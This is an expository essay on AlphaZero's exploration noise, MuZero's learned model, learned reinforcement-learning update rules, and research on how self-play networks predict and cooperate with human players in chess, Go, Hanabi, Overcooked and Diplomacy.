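A search can miss a good move if the policy gives it almost no probability. To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero add noise to the probabilities in the position where each search starts:

P(s, a) = 0.75 p_a + 0.25 η_a

Here p_a is the policy's probability for move a, and the noise η is a random set of probabilities that add up to 1. If a move has a policy probability of 0.001 and receives 0.2 from the noise, it starts the search with a probability of 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.051. The search will then try the move, but can still reject it if the results are bad.

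The random probabilities come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α determines how evenly they are spread. A small α concentrates the probability on a few moves. A common measure of how many moves share most of the noise is (nα + 1) / (α + 1), where n is the number of legal moves. If nα is 10, this gives 8.5 for chess, 9.6 for shogi and 10.7 for Go. Using the chess value of 0.3 in a Go position with 333 legal moves would spread the noise over about 78 moves, so it would have little effect on any one of them.

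This is presumably why the AlphaZero team made α smaller for games with more legal moves. The paper describes the noise as scaled "in proportion" to the number of moves in one passage and in inverse proportion in another, and the values fit the second description. The paper doesn't give the constant. If it is about 10, the typical number of legal moves, n, is 10 / α for each of the three values of α. KataGo uses α = 0.03 × 19² / n, or 10.83 / n, which gives slightly higher values of n.

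| Game | α | 10 / α | 10.83 / α | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.3 | 33 | 36 | 31 to 35 |
| Shogi | 0.15 | 67 | 72 | About 80 to 90 |
| Go | 0.03 | 333 | 361 | About 250 |

The match is good for chess and rough for the other two games. With a constant of 10, the published averages would give about 0.12 for shogi and 0.04 for Go. The designers may have rounded or had different positions in mind. An empty Go board has 361 places for a stone, and the number of legal moves falls as the board fills up.

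Someone reading the code could make this inference only after guessing the scaling rule. They would learn very little from it, because they also have the simulator and can count legal moves directly. The only other thing they might learn is what the designers considered a typical position. The chess average of 31 legal moves, for example, comes from more than 2.5 million recorded games. If the designers used an average like this, the code contains a statistic about human play, rounded to a single digit.

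An input reader would have to estimate α from how often unlikely moves appear in the games, which is much harder. The trained network retains a trace of the noise. Wu points out that the noise makes the search visit bad moves, and AlphaZero then trains its policy to predict those visits, which slightly raises the probability it gives to bad moves. But if there are n legal moves, the noise gives each one an average of 1 / n whatever the value of α, so the trace probably reflects n far more than α.

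KataGo removes most of this trace. Before training, it subtracts visits that the search made only because of the noise or a related exploration rule, unless the move turned out to be good. Without these changes to exploration and training targets, KataGo needed 1.25 times as much training to reach the same strength.

### Learning the update rule

DeepMind's programmers wrote the tree search, and none of it came from self-play, which was Marcus's objection. Researchers have since built systems that learn some of the parts people used to write, but the best-known one learns the training formula, not the search.

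*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarises the team's *Nature* work on a system called DiscoRL. In AlphaZero, people wrote the loss that determines how the network changes after each game. In DiscoRL, a second neural network, the meta-network, produces the loss. Each agent (a program that acts in a game) outputs a policy and some extra predictions with no specified meaning. The meta-network receives these outputs and the agent's rewards, and determines how both the policy and the predictions should change.

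The meta-network starts with random weights, so the update rule it produces is useless at first. A large population of agents learns with this shared rule, each in its own environment. The system measures how well the agents perform and adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have improved their performance. After many rounds, researchers can use the finished rule to train new agents in games that weren't used to develop it.

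The first rule, Disco57, was learned from 57 Atari games. A second, Disco103, was learned from those games and two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Oh and colleagues report that the rules matched or beat leading hand-designed methods on several benchmarks, and that performance improved with more varied environments. Some of the predictions whose meaning had not been specified in advance forecast large rewards and how random the agent's future choices would be.

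People still supplied the environments, their rewards, the measure of success and the procedure for improving the meta-network, and decided how much training to pay for. *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project that follows DiscoRL's procedure, reports that producing Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. GREMLIN's researchers set the lengths of their training runs mainly to fit their budget, and chose the standard optimiser that applies the learned rules.

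A learned rule may need less manual tuning than a hand-designed one. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested Disco103 in two tasks where agents had to work with partners that were also learning. Searching for better settings raised its score by 0.001 in one task and 0.016 in the other, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero. The same search raised the score of MAPPO, a hand-designed method, by 0.062 and 0.121, though only the first gain was clearly above zero.

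*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to write candidate learning rules as executable programs, while the agent's network design, the optimiser and the training loop stay fixed. Language models learn from human writing, including research on reinforcement learning, so this method automates the design work but brings in a great deal of human knowledge.

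DiscoRL avoids that source, but its environments also contain human choices. Atari's designers gave their games goals and scores that human players would understand. A rule learned from dozens of these games could contain more information about human tastes than AlphaZero's loss, which fits on one line and has no term specific to any game.

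## MuZero: learning without being given the rules

AlphaZero looks ahead using a simulator of the game that its programmers gave it. Its successor, MuZero, uses a model it learns from its own games. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) report that MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in all three board games, with a slight edge in Go, and set new records on Atari video games. They describe MuZero as needing no knowledge of the rules. This is nearly true of its search, but MuZero still gets information about the rules in other ways.

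### Representation, dynamics and prediction

MuZero has three functions, which are neural networks that train together:

- The representation function, h, turns recent observations into a hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t). Observations are board positions or screen images. A hidden state is a stack of numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
- The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
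- The prediction function, f, returns a policy and a value: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

Here k is the number of imagined moves since the actual position. Suppose the program is starting a chess game and considers e2–e4 with the reply e7–e5. AlphaZero's simulator would move both pawns, and the network would evaluate the new board. MuZero calculates s⁰ from the actual board and applies g twice to get s¹ and s². It then uses f to get a policy and value from s², without ever constructing a board for the imagined position.

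To train the model, the program takes a position from an earlier game, runs the dynamics function through the next five moves of that game, and compares its predictions with what happened:

l = Σ_{k=0}^{5} [ l^r(u_{t+k}, rᵏ) + l^v(z_{t+k}, vᵏ) + l^p(π_{t+k}, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The three terms in brackets measure how far the predicted reward, value and policy are from the actual reward u, the value target z (the final result, in a board game) and the search probabilities π. Board games have no rewards before the end, so the designers left out the reward term for these games.

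No term in this formula compares a hidden state with a board, so MuZero is free, in Schrittwieser and colleagues' words, to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

### What the search no longer gets from the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules to produce new positions, to exclude illegal moves and to recognise the end of a game. In MuZero, the dynamics function replaces the rules for the first of these uses.

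MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the root of the search tree. The root is the actual position, so the program can get the legal moves from the environment, the software that runs the game. Further down the tree, the search can follow an illegal move if the policy gives it some probability. This rarely happens, because illegal moves never appear in the training games and the network soon learns not to predict them.

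The search also has no signal that a game is over, so it can continue past a checkmate. Training therefore treats the end of a game as a state that no move can change, so the target value after a win is still a win, whatever moves follow.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found both kinds of impossible position in a search tree for Gomoku, a game won by the first player to get five stones in a row. One line of the search put a stone on an occupied point. In another, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the estimated value still favoured Black. The researchers also ran the model past the end of 500 games, and its values stayed accurate for about 10 extra moves.

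The table shows where each kind of information comes from.

| Information | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in the actual position | Simulator | Environment |
| Result of an imagined move | Simulator | Dynamics function |
| Legal moves after an imagined move | Simulator | Policy, with nothing excluded |
| End of the game within the search | Simulator | Value, with no special treatment |
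| Result of the actual game | Simulator | Environment |

For a board game, the environment is a program that contains the rules. AlphaZero uses this program in every simulation of its search, while MuZero uses it only for the moves it actually plays. The program still applies every convention, including castling and the 50-move limit, and the results MuZero learns from depend on all of them.

The designers also used the rules to describe moves to the dynamics function. They encoded each chess move as eight planes. One marks the starting square, and two describe the destination, including whether it is on the board. The other five give the type of promotion: queen, knight, bishop, rook or none. The designers could have used an unexplained number for each move, which would have required no knowledge of chess. With these planes, the network doesn't have to discover that a move takes a piece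 from one square to another.

### A history of 100 positions

For Go and shogi, MuZero receives the last eight positions, as AlphaZero did. For chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues increased the number to 100 "to allow correct prediction of draws". They don't explain the figure, but it matches the 50-move limit, which is 100 half-moves.

The same 100 positions also cover draws by repetition. AlphaZero's search can use the simulator to detect these draws, but MuZero's has to predict them from the hidden state, which therefore needs information about every earlier position that could recur. Captures and pawn moves can't be undone, so no position from before the most recent capture or pawn move can recur. If the game is still going, at most 99 half-moves have been played since that move. The positions after those half-moves, plus the one right after the capture or pawn move, make at most 100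 that might matter.

If each position still takes 14 planes, the history grows from 112 planes to 1,400. The designers had removed the draw rules from the search, but then had to make the input large enough for the network to learn them. They based its size on the 50-move limit, which people settled on centuries ago. A limit of 70 moves, as in shatranj, would have required 140 positions instead of 100.

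Shogi also has a repetition rule, and its fastest fourfold repetition takes 12 half-moves, too many for a history of eight positions to cover. The paper doesn't explain why only chess got a longer history. One likely reason is that strong chess programs draw most of their games, so errors in predicting draws would be especially harmful.

### Atari screens, joysticks and scores

MuZero also learned to play 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Nobody gave it the rules of these games or labelled which shapes on the screen were balls, walls or enemies. Its input was the last 32 screen images, each 96 × 96 pixels, with separate planes for red, green and blue. A fourth plane for each image recorded the action that led to it, since moving a joystick doesn't always have a visible effect. This makes 32 × 4 = 128 planes, or about 1.18 million numbers, 155 times as many as in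 AlphaZero's chess input.

Atari's designers made the games for human eyes and hands. Screens mix red, green and blue light because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. The console's 18 actions are the joystick's nine positions (eight directions and the centre), each with or without the button pressed.

MuZero records each past action as a plane filled with the number a/18, where a is the action's place in the list, so action 9 fills its plane with 0.5. Unlike the order of AlphaZero's piece planes, the order of this list could affect learning, because actions with similar numbers produce similar inputs. The effect is probably small, and it doesn't arise in the dynamics function's input, where each possible action has its own plane.

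#### Points and time

The reward in Atari is the score, so the people who designed each game decided what MuZero would try to achieve. Their scales differ enormously. MuZero averaged about 33 points in Freeway and 1.67 million in Atlantis. The program therefore compresses its reward and value targets with the function

h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1 + 0.001x)

which turns 10 points into 2.3 and 10,000 points into 109. A thousandfold difference becomes one of about 47 times.

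The value target is the sum of the next ten rewards and an estimate of everything after them, each multiplied by 0.997 for every step of delay. A point 231 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. Those 231 steps are about 15 seconds of play if the program chooses an action every fourth frame, as it did in its evaluations. The designers took the 0.997 factor from R2D2, an earlier Atari program.

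Games could last up to 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames at the 60 frames per second of American televisions. This limit is a research convention rather than part of the games, and it is a round number only in minutes.

#### Comparison with human players

Schrittwieser and colleagues report Atari results on a scale where 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the score of human testers:

normalised score = (MuZero − random) / (human − random)

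In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, this gives (864 − 1.72) / (30.47 − 1.72), or 2,999%. MuZero's median over the 57 games was 2,041%.

A second evaluation also used human play, starting from positions in expert players' games. MuZero's score in Boxing fell from 100 to 57, which suggests that it had learned less about situations it would not have reached by itself. MuZero did not train on any of this human play.

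MuZero did badly in a few games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, it got 0 points, compared with 4,753 for the human testers. A person who sees a key and a locked door in such a game can guess that the key opens the door.

### Removing the familiar pictures

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on such cues. They first built a small game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 key presses. Another 40 played the same game with unfamiliar textures in place of the pictures, and needed two minutes and 6,500 key presses. A curiosity-driven learning program, which seeks situations it can't yet predict, took about 4 million actions in both versions.

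The main experiment used a larger game modelled on Montezuma's Revenge. Players had to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy, but they were not told the goal. The researchers made several versions with the same structure and shortest solution, and had a different group of 120 people play each one.

| Version | Minutes | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
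| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6.0 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Pictures have misleading meanings, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Platforms and ladders also all look different from one another | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
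| Extra blocks hide which things are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

Nearly everyone went to the key before the door when the game had its original pictures, but only 42 of the 120 players did when it had plain blocks. So many people gave up on the hardest version that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The average of 20 minutes may therefore understate the difficulty.

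The larger game was too hard for the learning program, so Dubey and colleagues tested it on altered versions of the small one. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves, or the difference between platforms and empty space did not significantly affect its performance. The program needed nearly twice as many actions only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which works best when similar things look similar.

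These averages come from five runs per version, counting only those that succeeded, and the program was not MuZero. Still, the result fits what one would expect of any network that starts with random weights. A drawing of a key contains information about human life, but an untrained network cannot use it. During training, the network can learn that touching those pixels leads to a reward, just as it can for a plain block.

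Familiarity can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 participants went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### What the learned model contains

MuZero learns to predict only rewards, values and policies, so its hidden states can omit details that don't affect those predictions, such as the colour of a wall that never affects the score. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) cites MuZero as a demonstration that a model can be good enough for control while discarding details of what it observes.

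Value can also shape how the model arranges the information it keeps. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) projected a trained agent's hidden states into three dimensions and found that training had strongly warped the original space of situations according to their value.

#### Accuracy away from familiar play

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the model at least predicts rewards correctly. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play Breakout. They compared the total reward each model predicted for a series of actions with the total in the real game.

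The model's predictions were almost perfect for very short series of actions and got worse as the series grew longer, even when the agent itself chose the actions. The next test covered every possible series of a fixed length. The pole-balancing task has two actions, so series of eight actions gave 2⁸ = 256 possibilities. The model's error tended to be larger for series the agent was less likely to choose. The same pattern appeared in the other two games, with series of four actions.

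This limits what MuZero can discover by planning. When He and colleagues removed the policy's guidance and made the search explore all actions equally, the search failed completely in the spacecraft game and Breakout. Unguided search worked much better when it used the real game instead of the learned model. The policy therefore helps MuZero in a way AlphaZero doesn't need, by keeping the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

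A model like this is a poor substitute for a rulebook because it can predict the consequences of sensible moves very well while containing little about moves the agent never makes. However, the tests did not cover chess or Go, and the learned model performs well in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, and it still matched AlphaZero, which uses a perfect simulator, when both searched for 10 seconds. In Atari, longer searches stopped improving play at around 100 simulations.

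#### Turning hidden states back into pictures

Guei and colleagues trained MuZero together with a decoder, an extra network that tries to reconstruct the board or screen from the hidden state. They used Go on a 9 × 9 board, Gomoku and three Atari games: Breakout, Pong and Ms. Pacman.

In the board games, the decoder placed the stones accurately in positions like those from late in training. The pictures stayed clear for the first few imagined moves and were blurred after 20. Impossible positions, such as the one with two stones on a single point, were also blurred. The Atari pictures were worse. The ball was missing in Breakout even before any imagined moves, and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were indistinct. The on-screen scores tended to blur once the model predicted ahead.

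MuZero played well despite these errors. In Go, the average of 15 successive values was more accurate than a single value, probably because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. Larger searches made the program stronger in Go and Gomoku, but its scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

Training the decoder alongside MuZero may have changed the result, since it rewards the network for keeping visual details it might otherwise have dropped. Playing strength was about the same with and without the decoder, but the hidden states could still have differed.

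An earlier experiment avoided this problem. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) froze trained networks before fitting a decoder. Without any extra training signal, the decoder could reconstruct the current screen but not the screens the model predicted. The dynamics function had apparently either dropped most of the picture or stored it in a form the decoder couldn't read. Ye and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, a mismatch between the hidden states the two functions produce.

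EfficientZero adds a loss that pulls each predicted hidden state towards the one that the representation function calculates from the next real screen. This loss made predicted screens recognisable and helped the program learn from only two hours of play per game. Across 26 games, the program's mean score was 194% of the human level with the loss and 88% without it. Designers therefore have a practical reason, when data is scarce, to make the model retain more of the screen, including details that matter only to human players.

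#### Good results from inaccurate models

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, explain mathematically how training on values can favour a false model. Suppose a coin toss leads to a state worth +1 or a state worth −1. A model that correctly picks one of the two at random matches the actual outcome half the time and is wrong by 2 otherwise, so its average squared error is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. A model that always predicts an imaginary state worth 0 is wrong by 1 every time, so its average squared error is 1. Minimising this error therefore favours the second model, even though the state it predicts never occurs.

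MuZero's model, chess and Go are all deterministic, so this bias doesn't arise in those games. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that a deterministic model can be enough to predict values one step ahead in a random environment, without describing the possible outcomes.

Experiments on related programs found similar gaps. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three of them on simple physical tasks. They compared the hidden states each model predicted with those it later calculated from real observations. A score of 100% meant a perfect match. One of the programs, TD-MPC2, trains its model partly on rewards and values, as MuZero does. In a pole-swinging task, a version given exact positions and speeds earned a reward of 878, and its predictions scored 83% after 30 steps. A version given one image and the speeds earned almost as much,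 865, but its predictions scored 5%.

A model that has to predict the screen can't be so selective. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used a linear formula to estimate facts about Breakout from the internal numbers of two such models, IRIS and DIAMOND. The formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in the paddle's position and the score, and for 81–85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position. The same method works almost perfectly on raw pixels for the paddle and score, so only the result for the ball shows that the models had organised the information in the pixels. Both models still contain information about the score display, because they had to learn to draw it.

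## How well networks trained only on rules predict human players

A network trained only by playing against itself can predict some of the moves people make. Researchers measure this by giving it a position from a human game and checking whether its highest-probability move is the one the person played.

### AlphaGo Zero and professional Go

Silver and colleagues tested how well two versions of AlphaGo Zero predicted the moves in a collection of professional games. The larger version had 40 blocks of layers instead of 20 and trained for 40 days instead of three. For comparison, they trained a 20-block network on games between human amateurs.

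| Network | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting results |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, 20 blocks | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks | 51.3% | 0.180 |
| Trained on amateur games | 54.3% | 0.207 |

A Go position has about 250 legal moves on average, so random guessing would match a professional's move about 0.4% of the time. The self-play networks predicted moves within a few percentage points as accurately as the human-trained network, without having seen a human game. The comparison probably understates the value of human data, since the human-trained network learned from amateur games and the test used professional ones.

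The last column is the squared difference between the network's value and the actual result, divided by 4. A network that called every position even would have an error of 0.25. The 20-block self-play network removes 29% of that error, and the human-trained network removes 17%. (One sentence in the paper gives the human-trained network the advantage here, but the measured errors show the opposite.)

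Facts that follow from the rules can explain both results. If only one move saves a large group of stones, a professional and AlphaGo Zero will both usually find it. The rules also determine which side is winning, and professionals are good enough that the side with the better position usually wins. Amateurs lose from winning positions more often, so the outcomes of their games are probably a less reliable guide to which positions are good.

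A network can match many human moves and still play differently from humans. AlphaGo Zero needed less than 24 hours of training to defeat the player built from the human-trained network, although it matched fewer professional moves. It also rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals study. After 47 hours, the sequence it played most often was one that professionals also use, but it later switched to a variation they hadn't known. Self-play therefore recovered some of the professional tradition from the rules alone, then replaced it after finding something better.

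### Leela and Maia

Professionals' games can't show whether a network predicts weaker players. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested chess programs on games from the website Lichess, where the average rating was about 1,500. They made nine test sets of 10,000 games, one for each 100-point rating range from 1100 to 1900. They left out the first ten half-moves of each game, which many players memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

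The researchers tested versions of Leela from different stages of its self-play training. They also built Maia, which has a similar network but learns to predict human moves. Each of its nine versions trained on 12 million games from one rating range.

| Version | Best match with human moves | Rating range of those players |
|---|---|---|
| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100s |
| Leela 1600 | 31.4% | 1100s |
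| Leela 2200 | 37.1% | 1100s |
| Leela 2700 | 40.2% | 1400s |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900s |
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200s |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700s |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900s |

Leela's version numbers come from its own rating scale, which isn't comparable with Lichess's. As self-play made Leela stronger, its best match with human moves rose from 26% to 46%, although it trained on no human games. This is what we would expect from forced facts. Leela and Maia also both matched more human moves when one move was much better than the rest.

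Each version of Leela predicted human moves about equally well across the rating ranges. Leela 2700, for example, matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players rated near the level it had trained on.

Leela 3200 also chose the same move as Stockfish, another chess program, in 47% of the test positions, about as often as it matched the human players (46%). Stockfish also contained some human knowledge, because experts had written the rules it used to evaluate positions. But Leela's agreement with people doesn't show that it contains a model of them, any more than its agreement with Stockfish shows that it contains a model of Stockfish.

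Leela 3200 agreed with Maia 1900 even more often, in 63% of positions. Maia predicts the move that players of a given strength are most likely to choose, which leaves out many individual mistakes. The most popular move in a large group is probably better than a typical member's move, and so more likely to match Leela's. The similar designs of the two networks may also contribute to the agreement.

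Later work replaced the nine versions with one network that receives both players' ratings. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, compared it with Leela on three groups of players:

| Players | Leela 3200 | Maia-2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled (rated up to 1600) | 39.97% | 51.72% | 11.75 |
| Advanced | 44.29% | 54.15% | 9.86 |
| Master | 47.75% | 53.87% | 6.12 |

Training on human games improves move prediction most for weaker players, whose moves are further from the best ones. The improvement is only about half as large for masters.

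The latest version, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of moves in a different set of 884,049 positions from fast games, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. *Matilda* (2026), a project that builds on Maia-3, calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves. Monroe and colleagues used the same basic network design for Maia-3, which trained on human games, and for their version of Leela, which trained on self-play. The design works for both, and the training games determine which moves the network learns to predict.

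### Mistakes and differences between players

AlphaZero's inputs don't include any information about who is playing, such as ratings, or about the time left on the clock. The network therefore gives the same move probabilities for a beginner and a master who reach the same position by the same moves.

A network that isn't given players' ratings makes the same prediction for weak and strong players in the same position. This matters little if both would play the same move, but often they wouldn't. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) collected more than a million positions where Maia-2's top prediction changes with the rating it receives. In these positions, it predicts a blunder, a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, at the lowest rating and the best move at the highest. A network without ratings can have only one of these moves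 as its top prediction. Self-play training favours the best move, because the network learns to imitate a search for winning moves.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Leela and Maia both predicted human moves less accurately as the quality of those moves fell. Maia was nearly always more accurate than Leela, even on blunders. Adding a short tree search to Maia lowered its match rate by 5 to 10 points. Search makes a program stronger by steering it away from losing moves, including those that people play.

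Past moves also help predict what people will play, even when they don't affect the best move. Giving Maia the previous 12 half-moves raised the share of human moves it matched by about 3 percentage points, perhaps because earlier moves show what a player is planning. In *Otter* (2026), a network that received only the position matched 47.6% of human moves, while the full model, which also uses the game's history and clock times, matched 55.2%. A player with ten seconds left may play a move they would reject with ten minutes, and the rules of chess don't determine which move that will be.

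Individual style is harder to capture. According to *Matilda*, earlier researchers trained Maia further on one person's games and matched that player's moves 4 to 5 points more often, but this took at least 5,000 games per player. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.5% from a similar approach with Maia-2. Another program could identify players from their games with high accuracy, so people have recognisable styles, but self-play has no way to learn them.

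### When the other player is a partner

A chess program can beat people without predicting their mistakes, because an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps it. When a program cooperates with a person, an unexpected mistake by its partner can hurt its results. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive one, the program's predicted score is 3, and it gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative one, it chooses a plan worth 8 if its partner plays correctly, and gets 1 when the partner errs.

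Cooperation can fail even when neither partner makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They score 1 point if they both pull the same one of the first nine, and 0.9 if they both pull the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because two copies of the same program can agree on it. Two programs trained separately would then match only about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, which stands out because its payoff is different.

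The choice among the nine levers is a convention that the rules don't determine. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) uses the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with more than one possible solution. Driving on the left is an example. A self-play program will learn some convention if the game rewards it, but nothing in its training favors the one people use.

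#### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about colours and numbers, and try to play the cards in the right order to score up to 25 points. Experienced partners read extra meaning into hints, so "these are red" might mean "play your newest card".

Hu and colleagues trained 12 programs by self-play. The programs scored 23.97 on average when paired with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pair, one program gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

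Twenty members of a board game club then played with two programs. The first, a stronger self-play program, scored 20.99 with others that differed only in their random starting numbers. With people it averaged 9.15, and 85% of the games ended early because the players had made too many errors. The second used other-play, a method that randomly swaps the colours for each partner during training so that a hint of "red" can't acquire a secret meaning that "blue" lacks. It averaged 15.75 with people, and 45% of its games ended early.

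The other-play program was also trained without human data. It was easier to play with because it used fewer arbitrary conventions, so its higher score isn't evidence that it encoded more knowledge about people. The researchers did have to specify that the colours are interchangeable, but this is a fact about the rules.

Removing arbitrary habits solves only part of the problem. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) tested a method on three-player Hanabi whose basic version doesn't use conventions. Its programs averaged 20.41 with separately trained partners, compared with 17.36 for other-play. With a program that imitates human players, they averaged only 13.10, compared with 12.18 for other-play. Separately trained programs could therefore cooperate well with one another and still miss much of what human players expect. *The Convention Gap* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that scores between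 AI players need not predict how well they cooperate with people.

#### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested cooperation in a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooking video game. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for 20 points. The team recorded people playing together in five kitchens and trained a simple network to imitate them. They then trained one program with this imitation of a human as its partner, and others only with AI partners.

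Sixty people each played with one of the programs in all five kitchens. The program trained with the human imitation scored higher than the self-play program overall (p = 0.01). It was clearly better in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. This analysis left out games in which the person didn't seem to be trying. With those games included, the difference from self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

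The self-play programs had habits that made sense only when their partner was a copy of themselves. In one kitchen with two pots, the program used only the top one, and stood waiting for soup while its human partner filled the other. In another, it moved as if everyone went around the counter in one direction, and kept bumping into people who went the other way. Carroll and colleagues also measured how well each program's policy predicted the human players' actions. The self-play policies predicted them poorly, often giving almost no probability to what the person did next.

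Another possible explanation is that the human imitation behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so training with it prepared the program for more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain the result, but later work shows that varied training can help without human data. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), a program that had practised with several conventions played with 25 people in one of these kitchens. It was the only one of four programs to beat the average score of 3.25 that people got with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested six methods with 73 people and reports the best results from a program trained with both varied partners and varied kitchens.

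Practice with many partners can prepare a program for the different ways people might pursue the game's goal, but it may not help if they want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves, so programs trained only to score points always make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may still want to make tomato soup, but the scoring doesn't account for that preference. When one such program was paired with a person, it ruined their plan to make tomato soup.

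#### Diplomacy

Researchers can use the board game Diplomacy to compare competition and cooperation with one learning method. Seven players fight over a map of Europe, and an attack often needs support from another player's army, whose order must match the attack exactly. In the version researchers used, players can't talk, so they have to guess each other's plans from their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy by self-play without human data. In a two-player version, it won 87% of 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player version, the researchers tested one program against six copies of another. A program that did as well as its opponents would score 1/7, or 14.3%.

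| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet, trained on human games | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot, trained on human games and using search | 11.0% |
| DORA | A program that started from human games and improved by self-play | 2.2% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA from the first run | 3.2% |

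DORA beat the weakest of the human-trained programs but did worse than average against the other two. SearchBot did even worse among six copies of DORA. Each group had its own way of playing, and a lone player from outside the group did badly. The last two rows show the same result between two runs of the same method, so the difference isn't only between humans and machines.

*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) gives a mathematical condition under which self-play should work against new opponents. The game must be close to a set of separate two-player contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A small version of Hanabi is far from meeting this condition.

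Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, solved much of the problem by keeping self-play close to human habits. Their program, Diplodocus, chooses move probabilities π to maximise

u(π) − λ · D(π‖τ)

where u is the expected score, τ is the set of move probabilities from a network that imitates people, and D measures how far π is from τ. The constant λ sets the price of departing from human play. If λ is 0.1 and people choose an order 1% of the time, always choosing it costs 0.1 × ln(100) = 0.46. An order that people choose half the time costs only 0.1 × ln(2) = 0.07. The program can still make an unusual move, but only if the gain is large enough.

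Two versions of Diplodocus took part in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. One program and six humans played anonymously in each game. The two versions had the highest average scores of all participants who played more than two games.

### Prediction and representation

Comparing AlphaGo Zero's moves with human games measures how well its moves predict human play, but doesn't show that the network represents humans. A pocket calculator will match most of a schoolchild's answers on an arithmetic test without containing any information about children, and AlphaGo Zero's agreement with professionals' moves could be similar.

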